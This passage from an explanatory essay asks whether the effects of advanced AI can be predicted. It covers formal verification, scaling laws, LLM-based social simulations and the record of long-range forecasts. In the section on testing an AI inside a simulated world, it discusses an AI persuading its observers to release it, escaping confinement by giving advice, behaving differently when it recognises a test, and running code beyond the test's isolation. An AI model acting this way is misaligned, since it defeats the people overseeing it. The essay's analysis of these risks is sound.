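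Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model is close enough to the world. He would rather people spent that time thinking directly about what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that engineers have never had proofs about how a machine will fare in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the total failure risk to software. If proofs had eliminated the software risk, about 40 per cent of missions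 would still have failed.

Dickson thinks most of the serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. To know exactly what a new virus would do to someone, a modeller would have to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which Dickson considers perhaps the most advanced cell simulation at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The modeller would also need to know the body's starting state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes, enough to fill more than a thousand one-terabyte drives.

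Small errors in that starting data can matter a great deal. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. The uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million, to the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so nobody, however intelligent, could predict where the ball goes after that.

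The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, just as someone who can't predict where the pinball will be after 12 bounces can still predict that it will be under the glass. As long as the range of outcomes the model allows always includes what really happens, anything proved about the whole range also holds for the world.

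The reply also holds that there are options between certainty and a guess. A verifier could prove that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent, which is much weaker than proving that it will never happen. The proof might cover only a short period, after which the AI would have to pass verification again or hand over to a backup. Meanwhile, a monitor could compare the world model's predictions with what was happening and switch to the backup if they diverged. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn such a model as they work and correct it when they find errors, though this is so far a research agenda.

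A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he sets the standard too high, because nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The commenter is right about known pathogens, but such a synthesiser could still make a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

These replies work well for machines whose limits engineers understand, such as generators and synthesisers, but much less well for harms that depend on how people react. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, when the person who reads it might post it, put it in a speech or email it to anybody. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be accurate, but no answer would pass. To approve any answer, it would have to rule out some reactions, and that requires a theory of how people behave. If Dalrymple's approach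 succeeds, a regulator could learn a good deal from it about whether an AI will damage the grid, but very little about how the AI will affect wages or elections.

The British government has been funding research into how far the approach can go. ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and hired Dalrymple to direct it. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple had described.

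In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for a new organisation that would have developed the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. ARIA had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but its programme page describes progress since then as "falsifying" that hypothesis.

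Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in her May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Funding has moved to tools that help AI agents write software with proofs that it is correct, with cybersecurity first. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break them. The call opened on 4 September, the first decisions are due on 30 November, and the programme ends in late 2027.

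So the programme now works mainly on proving properties of the software that AI writes, and much less on proving properties of the AI. This is a sensible use of the tools, since a verified firewall would keep working whatever kind of AI attacked it. But although this helps society withstand an unpredictable AI, it doesn't make the AI's behaviour easier to predict.

### Predicting what a model will be able to do

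Dalrymple attributed the change to the previous 12 months, in which every new leading model had been more capable than he expected at that point. He knows the field well, so his surprise is some evidence that capabilities are hard to predict, although researchers have methods that don't depend on one person's expectations.

Scaling laws are the best-known way to predict a language model's performance before training it. When developers train a model with more computing power and data, its errors in predicting text usually fall along a smooth curve. They can train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate how well a large one will predict text. But skill at the tasks users care about, such as writing code or answering medical questions, follows less regularly from skill at predicting text.

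In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data to see how often performance on downstream tasks, suitably transformed, followed a linear trend. The fit was close in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

Others have had better results under more controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the intermediate step and predicts test scores directly from the computing power used in training. It reports that, across 130 experiments and twelve popular tests, scores on several of the tests rose predictably. The largest model had 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by the standards of the leading companies.

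*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by the three researchers behind the 39 per cent figure and two others, replaces the simple curve with a neural network. They trained the network on saved snapshots of publicly available models to predict later results from earlier ones. On 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were wrong by 1.99 per cent on average, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. The low average error is impressive, but it can hide a large error on the one ability that a regulator is worried about.

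Prediction is harder because developers train models further after the main training run, to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Models that used similar amounts of computing power can therefore end up with very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a boundary near the top of what models trained with a given amount of computing power achieve after this further work, rather than forecasting a single score. The boundary is often more useful for safety, because a regulator wants to know what a model might be able to do once further training has brought out its full abilities.

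All these methods predict scores on existing tests, so they are little help with an ability no one has written a test for. And as with the bookkeeping system that could also falsify accounts, even with a perfect forecast of a model's skill, people could learn how it will use that skill only by watching it.

### Watching it in a simulated world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a cautious way to study an advanced AI's behaviour before release in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). People would create the AI inside a simulated world, observe it there, and give it access to the real world only if they liked what they saw.

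Chalmers argued that for this to be safe, very little should pass between the two worlds. Information about the real world should not get in, because AIs that learned about people might work out how to influence them. Information coming out is also a risk, because an AI that could talk to its observers might persuade them to release it. But he recognised that a perfect seal would defeat the purpose, because the observers would learn nothing.

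Vinge had already doubted that confinement could work. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the guards' time. Vinge had little doubt that, given years to think, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free him.

Even if the seal holds, the observers would know only how the AI behaves in the simulated world, and would have to decide whether it will behave the same way in theirs. A simple world with no banks, laboratories or armies can't show them what the AI would do with access to any of these. Adding them would make the test more realistic, but it would also reveal a lot about the real world to the AI, which the seal was meant to prevent. Chalmers's method is probably better at exposing a system that behaves badly from the start than at clearing one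 that behaves well. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

A test could also do harm while it is running, if the system can reach computers outside the test. The system would not have to be superintelligent, since today's AI agents already write software with little human help, and a mistake in isolating the test could let them run that software on other people's machines.

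## Can society's response to advanced AI be simulated?

Testing an AI reveals little about how employers, voters and governments will respond to it. Some researchers hope to find out by simulating society on a computer, adding a new technology or policy, and watching what happens.

### How an agent-based simulation works

In an agent-based simulation, the programmer writes rules for individual people or firms, called agents, rather than an equation for society as a whole. The computer then calculates what happens when many agents follow those rules at once.

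Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, illustrate the method with a model of how new products spread, which Frank Bass published in 1969. Applied to an AI office system that does drafting and bookkeeping, it would run like this:

1. The programmer creates a thousand firms and links each one to the firms it deals with.
2. She gives them all the same rule. Each year, a firm without the system has a probability *p* of adopting it because of advertising and news. It has a second chance to adopt by imitation, with a probability of *q* times the share of its linked firms that already use the system.
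3. The computer draws random numbers to decide which firms adopt that year.
4. It updates the shares and moves on to the next year.
5. The programmer repeats the whole run with other random numbers and other values of *p* and *q*, to see which results hold up.

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.15. A firm whose partners have all ignored the system has a 1 per cent chance of adopting it that year. If four of its ten partners use it, the chance of imitation is 0.15 × 0.4, or 6 per cent, and the total chance is 1 − (0.99 × 0.94), or about 7 per cent. If all ten use it, the total is about 16 per cent. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up as firms copy one another, and slows again when few are left to adopt it. This curve emerges from the firms' choices without being written into the program, and anyone can trace why it appears.

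But someone has to choose *p* and *q*, and for a new product that means guessing from older products. The simulated firms also can't haggle, lobby for a subsidy or use the software in ways the programmer didn't think of.

Language models remove some of that rigidity. The program sends a language model a description of a person, a record of their recent experiences, and the situation they face. It then turns the model's written reply into an action and adds it to the record. Such agents can respond to a rumour or a new law even if nobody has written a rule for it. An early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), placed 25 of them in a virtual town called Smallville. Over two simulated days, the share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 17 to 74 per cent.

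Zeng and his co-authors think this realism creates problems. A step in the Bass model represents a year, but a conversation lasts a few minutes, so the modeller has to let one short chat represent a year of changing one's mind. If she tells the agents to adopt once enough neighbours have, the conversations have no effect and the agents are just following the rule again. If she doesn't, she may be unable to explain why adoption rose. An agent playing a cautious traditionalist might also buy an unproven gadget because another agent "reminded" it of a demonstration it never saw.

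### Ten thousand agents, and a billion

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University in Beijing, is one of the most ambitious simulators. It places more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city with roads, an economy and a social network. Each agent has a profile, needs, emotions and relationships, which affect where it goes, what it buys and whom it contacts. The agents average nearly 500 interactions a day, of which about 466 are requests for information about the city and only nine are messages to other agents.

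The team's best check used Hurricane Dorian, which struck the south-eastern United States in 2019. They gave 1,000 agents the profiles of people in Columbia, South Carolina, and fed them weather updates. The share of agents in an area who travelled on a given day fell from 70 to 90 per cent before the storm to about 30 per cent during it, then recovered. Real travel data showed a similar fall and recovery, although the match was worse at the storm's peak.

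They also gave every agent $1,000 a month. Spending rose and depression scores fell, which they say resembles the results of a basic-income trial in Texas. They compared only the direction of the changes. The comparison also can't confirm the effects of paying a whole society, because trials in Texas have paid too small a share of residents to change rents or wages much. The dividend in the Plan A scenario would go to every American adult and start at nearly $4,000 a month.

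Other results are less well supported. In the simulation by Piao and colleagues, 89 per cent of agents discussing gun control became more moderate when they heard only from the opposing side, but the researchers give no human figures for comparison. In an American experiment in 2017, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that repeated messages from the other political side. After a month, the Republicans had become more conservative. The experiment and the simulation were set up differently, so Bail's finding doesn't refute the simulation, but it is a good reason to doubt the 89 per cent figure.

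Light Society is far larger. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He et al., 2025) used it to study how opinions spread through a network of a billion agents. The agents came from 10,000 profiles based on the World Values Survey, so each profile had about 100,000 copies. One statement the agents argued over was "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment".

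Asking a language model to play out every conversation would have cost too much, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate the language model's answers. They checked the network mainly against the language model. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions changed in similar ways over time whether the small network handled none of the conversations or all of them. But when the team compared five kinds of small network on the unemployment statement, the networks were off by 9 to 19 percentage points on the share of conversations that changed someone's mind. The team used the most accurate of the five for the billion-agent run.

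In a game where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can refuse, the agents offered 41 on average, within the 40 to 50 that human players usually offer.

Five runs of the billion-agent simulation, on whether the Earth is flat, gave almost identical results. This shows that the simulation is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong. Changing the agents' language had a much bigger effect. On a statement about short videos, agents changed their minds in 30 per cent of conversations in Chinese and 25 per cent in French.

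Guan and colleagues say that researchers should treat such results as hypotheses to test, not as evidence about real societies. The unemployment run shows why. The population drifted towards neutrality even when the most influential agents were split between disagreement and neutrality. The team concluded that the agents had a built-in leaning in favour of the statement. Their starting opinions were random, so the leaning must have come from the language model. The result is therefore probably a better guide to what people have written about AI than to what they will do when it takes their jobs.

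### How well do simulated people match real ones?

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views. The team then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

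The study's well-known figure of 85 per cent compares the agents' accuracy with people's own consistency. In the original version, the agents gave the same answer as their human counterparts 69 per cent of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives 0.85. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) correctly describes the agents as 85 per cent as accurate as people's own second attempts, but the figure is easy to misread, since the agents got nearly one answer in three wrong.

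A revised version of the study uses a newer model and adds survey answers to the interviews. Its agents match about 73 per cent of answers, compared with 80 per cent for the people themselves. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would score about 59 per cent, so the personal information helps. Some of the improvement requires no prediction, because the interviews directly state the answer to about one question in ten.

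The agents do worse at predicting what people will do when something is at stake. In five economic games, none of the agents built by prompting a model predicted individual choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone. In five psychology experiments, the agents ranked the effects well by size but overestimated them by a median factor of about five. A government testing a retraining grant on such agents might correctly find that it helps but greatly overestimate how much.

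Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much weaker results on unfamiliar questions. They built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then compared each person with their twin in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They had registered the outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick favorable ones afterwards.

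| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the real person's on the scale, so even random answers score well. Twins given five hundred answers scored barely higher than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The five hundred answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would answer higher than others, but it stayed low. The twins estimated the whole group's average answer about as well as a survey of ten real people would.

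Some recent systems predict differences between groups better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that predicted the direction of a difference correctly in 84.3 per cent of cases, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On survey questions kept out of its training, the system put about 4.5 per cent of answers in the wrong category, while assuming that every group gave the national answers would have misplaced about 5.6 per cent. The gain is small, and those questions came from families of surveys that the system had seen in training.

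*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses such tools to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. An accurate result would show what people think of the document now, but they may react very differently after living with the strategy's effects.

### How accurate individuals can produce the wrong crowd

A simulation that matched nearly every individual could still be wrong about what they would do together, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with the example of an imaginary riot.

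A hundred people stand in a square, and each will riot once enough others are rioting. One person needs no others, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs no others breaks a window, the person who needs one joins in, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter had needed two, nobody would have joined the first rioter. A simulation that made only this mistake would be right about the other 99 people but would predict one rioter instead of a hundred.

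If the modeller gave everyone the average threshold of about 50, nobody would break the first window. Language models tend to make this kind of mistake. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, say that the models act like an "average persona" because training rewards common responses and discourages rare ones. A simulation can then get the average opinion right while leaving out the unusual people who start riots, found companies or refuse to upgrade.

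Many simulation studies don't check whether their agents vary as much as real people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies and found that 14 compared their results with real data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked how much the agents differed from one another. Most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do. Park and colleagues' newer agents show 87 per cent of the human spread of answers, compared with 70 per cent when the model is given only demographic facts. The newer agents' opinions also match political ideology more closely than real people's do. Park and colleagues warn that simulating individuals accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate simulation of the population.

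Institutions can matter more than the agents do. Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the same population can behave very differently under different voting rules, prices or recommendation algorithms. Whether laid-off clerks organise may depend on how long their benefits last and whether a social network shows them one another's posts. If the simulation contains only agents exchanging messages, a modeller might attribute behaviour to the clerks' characters when the benefit rules caused it.

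### How fast do small errors grow?

Whether Granovetter's riot happens depends on one person's threshold, and nobody will ever measure everyone's thresholds exactly. If errors grow exponentially, better measurement extends predictions only slightly further into the future.

Suppose errors double every two days, roughly the rate meteorologists have estimated for large weather patterns. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains about ten doublings, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so her forecast stays useful for about twenty days longer. Another thousandfold improvement gains another twenty days. To gain twenty years, she would have to improve her measurements by a factor about 1,100 digits long.

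Nobody has measured how long small differences take to double in a society, and there probably isn't a single figure. But a 2006 experiment by the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts shows that small chance differences can grow among real people. They offered about 14,000 website visitors 48 songs by unknown bands, and assigned many of the visitors to eight separate "worlds" in which they could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but one song finished first in one world and fortieth in another.

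The experiment also shows that some predictions are still possible. The songs that people liked best when they couldn't see one another's choices rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well. Similarly, a meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July but can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Error growth rules out predicting the path of the AI transition in detail, but it needn't prevent us from estimating the probabilities of broad outcomes. We would still need a model that represents the causes correctly, as meteorologists have for the seasons.

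In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors that grow during a language-model simulation from errors that pull every agent towards the model's default opinion. The second kind can be harder to notice, because the agents reach a false consensus and repeated runs give similar results. This part of their review is a framework for future tests, not a measurement. They also conclude that researchers can't currently justify using such simulations for precise forecasts of elections or policy effects.

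### A society nobody has observed

Modellers usually test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces past events. With a language model this test can be misleading, because the model's training text may describe what happened. Wu and colleagues note that removing names and dates doesn't fully solve this, since the model can often still identify the event. The agents in the hurricane experiment may have stayed at home partly because the model had learned from news reports about Dorian.

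No past society has had a superintelligence, so a model has no such society to reproduce. Its agents would have to react to something that no one in the training data had lived through. Li and Tao warn that even agents specially trained to imitate people may fail when conditions differ from those in their training, as they would in a test of a future society.

Prediction can be poor even in a familiar society with plenty of data. Salganik, Ian Lundberg and many colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child, and gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to the child's ninth year. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld the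 true answers for some of the families.

A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using modern machine learning. The organisers scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means a perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries barely beat a simple statistical model that used four pieces of information.

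The challenge concerned individual families, and group totals are often easier to predict. An insurer can predict the number of crashes next year quite well without knowing which drivers will crash. But the insurer assumes that next year will be much like this one, and transformative AI would, by definition, make that assumption false.

Still, people would presumably go on caring about their children, resenting unfairness and copying their neighbours. A modeller might reasonably rely on these tendencies to simulate the first years of the AI office system, but they would be much less useful for simulating a world in which a superintelligence ran most companies and advised most governments.

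### Putting the AI inside the model

The simulation would also have to include the AI. If a superintelligence invented a new kind of company, negotiated with governments and persuaded voters, its choices would shape society as much as anyone's. To simulate those choices, a modeller would have to predict what a superintelligence would do, which Vinge thought impossible.

For an existing system, she can easily connect the real AI to the simulated society. Developers could let an office system do the accounts of a thousand simulated firms and see which mistakes spread. They would have to build a superintelligence before they could test it this way, so the method can't help anyone who wants the outcome simulated before it is built. It could still inform a decision about release, but the developers would face the same difficulties as when they test an AI inside a simulated world.

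The modeller can instead leave out the AI's reasoning and represent only its effects. She might assume that the AI halves the cost of legal work one year and the cost of drug discovery the next. This makes the model much easier to run, but she can learn only what would follow if her assumptions were true.

### When people react to the forecast

A simulation worth waiting for would presumably influence what people do, and in doing so it might make its own results wrong.

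A public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's clerks would lose their jobs next year if no forecast were published. A warning leads some of them to retrain, so every 10 points in the published forecast prevents 6 points of job losses. If the government publishes a forecast of 40 per cent, only 16 per cent lose their jobs, and the forecast is wrong. But if it publishes 25 per cent, the warning prevents 15 points of losses and 25 per cent lose their jobs, as forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast exists as long as people's response changes smoothly with the published figure. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, which is hard.

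Publishing a prediction can make it false if people respond to it abruptly. Suppose a government will ban an AI if the official simulation predicts catastrophe and release it otherwise, and that releasing it would be catastrophic. A prediction of catastrophe would then be false because the government would ban the AI, and a prediction of safety would be false because the government would release it.

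A conditional forecast avoids this. The government only needs to know whether there would be a catastrophe if it released the AI, and a ban doesn't make that forecast false. But a ban also means that nobody finds out whether the forecast was true, so people would have trouble learning whether to trust the forecaster.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). Any device that is part of the universe it makes predictions about, however powerful it is and whatever the laws of physics are, can't reliably answer at least one question about that universe. For example, if a computer is asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Wolpert also shows that two devices that can be set up independently can't both be guaranteed to predict each other. This would matter if the United States and China each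 had a simulator and wanted to use it to predict what the other's would recommend.

His theorem rules out a machine that can answer every question about its own world. It doesn't show that questions about wages or the risk of war are among those the machine can't answer. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that AI's effects are unknowable would have to show that questions about those effects refer back to the predictor, as the question about the ban does.

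### Could the simulated people suffer?

Some of these obstacles give modellers a reason to add more detail, but enough detail might create a moral problem. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers a machine that simulates human minds in such detail that they are conscious. If it ran them through a famine a million times to see how people would respond, it might cause enormous suffering, and deleting them afterwards might amount to killing them. He calls this "mind crime". Philosophers dispute whether a computation can be conscious, but anyone who thinks it fairly likely has a strong reason not to simulate a disaster in that much detail.

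Useful models can be far coarser. Each firm in the Bass model is little more than a record of whether it has adopted a product, so running the model harms nobody. Most of Light Society's billion agents are rows in a table that a small network updates. In *AgentSociety*, an agent's emotion, such as "Resentment", is a label that the program stores and passes to a language model. Some people think that large language models themselves might have experiences, and for them coarseness doesn't fully answer the concern about harm. Coarse models also won't satisfy anyone who wants a detailed simulation before AI development continues.

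### Economic models and crisis games

Economists have long studied automation with coarse models, often by treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking what happens as machines take over more of them. Suppose a clerk needs ten hours to prepare a set of accounts, and AI learns to do nine of those hours' work almost instantly. The clerk can now prepare ten times as many accounts. If customers want that many, the hour she still spends on each set becomes very valuable, and her pay rises sharply. But if a small further gain in capability lets AI do the tenth hour's work too, the firm no longer needs her and dismisses her.

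Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh develop a much fuller version in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may keep rising forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that, if automation frees workers faster than companies build the equipment and premises needed to employ them. A government could use this to decide what to watch, such as whether investment is keeping up with automation. But the likelihood of each scenario remains unknown, because the result depends on how complex human tasks are, which Korinek and Suh have to assume.

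Different assumptions about AI can produce very different economic results. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would take over or assist with tasks that make up about 4.6 per cent of the economy and cut their costs by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. In Plan A, the economy grows by about 50 per cent in a single year. Acemoglu assumed AI much like the systems of the time, while the scenario assumes machines that can do nearly all work and build more machines. Most of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, which economic modelling cannot settle.

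In crisis games, such as the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, people play leaders and an organiser describes the consequences of their moves, which can include moves that no economic model contains. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, 2024) describes what the organisers of an older game, Intelligence Rising, learned from 43 games. Players often negotiated international agreements and then struggled to keep them in force. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team that had fallen behind could steal its rivals' technology.

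An American military exercise in 2002, Millennium Challenge, shows how useful a surprising move can be. Paul Van Riper, a retired general, commanded the side that the planners expected to lose. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the other side couldn't intercept them, and attacked its fleet with missiles and swarms of small boats, "sinking" 16 ships. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. His attack revealed a weakness the planners had missed, but it didn't show how likely a real enemy was to try such an attack, or to succeed.

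Running more games wouldn't supply that probability. If 30 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had ended in disaster, the frequency would have described only those players under those rules. Real leaders have more to lose, get more advice and can take months over a decision. The organiser also has to decide how quickly AI improves and whether a safety measure works, so her beliefs about AI help to determine how often games end in disaster.

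Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but the results would depend on how closely the models played like people. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 100 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts largely agreed overall but differed significantly in particular actions, including how aggressive they were, and these differences varied by model. For now, such games are most useful for producing moves for human experts to examine. Taillandier and colleagues also think language-model agents are well suited to this use.

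## How accurate have forecasts of technology and AI been?

A forecaster can estimate a probability without a simulation, by studying past trends and similar cases and questioning experts. If she records many such estimates about events that other people can later check, they can learn how far to trust her.

Few people have left a record of checkable forecasts about the distant future. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, one forecaster expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, and another expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would count as one of those machines. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier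 to score, because anyone can compare it with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

Even precise forecasts seldom came with a stated confidence. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who was 50 per cent sure of each, but a bad one for someone who was 90 per cent sure. Muehlhauser also usually couldn't tell how hard the questions had been, because nobody at the time had recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted.

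A few researchers have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts the book among the most famous and respected of its kind. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel assess the list, and the panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived as predicted, although the forecasts about computers and communications were about 80 per cent correct. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018 when they assessed forecasts of military technology from the 1990s. Forecasts about handling information had been more accurate than those about physical effects such as firepower.

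The cost of computing fell steadily for decades, so forecasters who expected the trend to continue did well. That's mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, since AI depends on computing. But the hundred innovations were mostly machines and techniques, and someone can correctly forecast a machine without knowing what people will do with it. Muehlhauser also thought that the retrospective studies he found, including Albright's, had many of the same weaknesses as the forecasts.

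### Scoring a forecast after 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used better data. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and particular borders to change, within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year periods had ended by 2022. Tetlock chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them.

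The team marked them mainly with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened:

(*f* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that in 1997 she gave a 90 per cent chance that Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so she scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01. If Pakistan had never declared itself a nuclear power, she would have scored (0.9 − 0)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

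Specialists forecast nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also did better than a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. Specialists did no better than generalists on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, and accuracy fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. Each extra year raised the average score, where higher is worse, by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and about 0.005 on borders. A 25-year forecast therefore scored about 0.04 worse than a 5-year forecast on nuclear weapons and about 0.1 worse on borders.

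*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measured how well forecasters could distinguish countries that went nuclear within 25 years from those that didn't. Given one country of each kind, the specialists would have assigned a higher probability to the one that went nuclear about 97 per cent of the time, and the generalists about 89 per cent. The paper suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

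Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that these results can support only limited conclusions. They had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and only three countries changed their nuclear status. The questions were easy and the period was calm. Still, a small group of specialists showed some skill at forecasting nuclear weapons decades ahead, although some people had claimed that nobody could do this for any geopolitical question.

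Their results on nuclear war are more troubling for forecasting catastrophes. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5 per cent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for the next 50 and 100 years, so the specialists' better score doesn't help anyone choose between the groups' longer-term forecasts.

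The Brier score also gives only a light penalty to forecasters who dismiss a disaster that then happens. A forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 10 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The first forecaster then scores 4.6 and the second 2.3. No scoring rule helps with human extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

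People also tend to underestimate how quickly a small risk grows over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10 per cent or more raised it too little for longer periods, though the proliferation specialists came closest to the correct figure.

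### How fast AI would improve

Forecasters get feedback much more quickly on AI, because researchers publish new test results every few weeks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the threats, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

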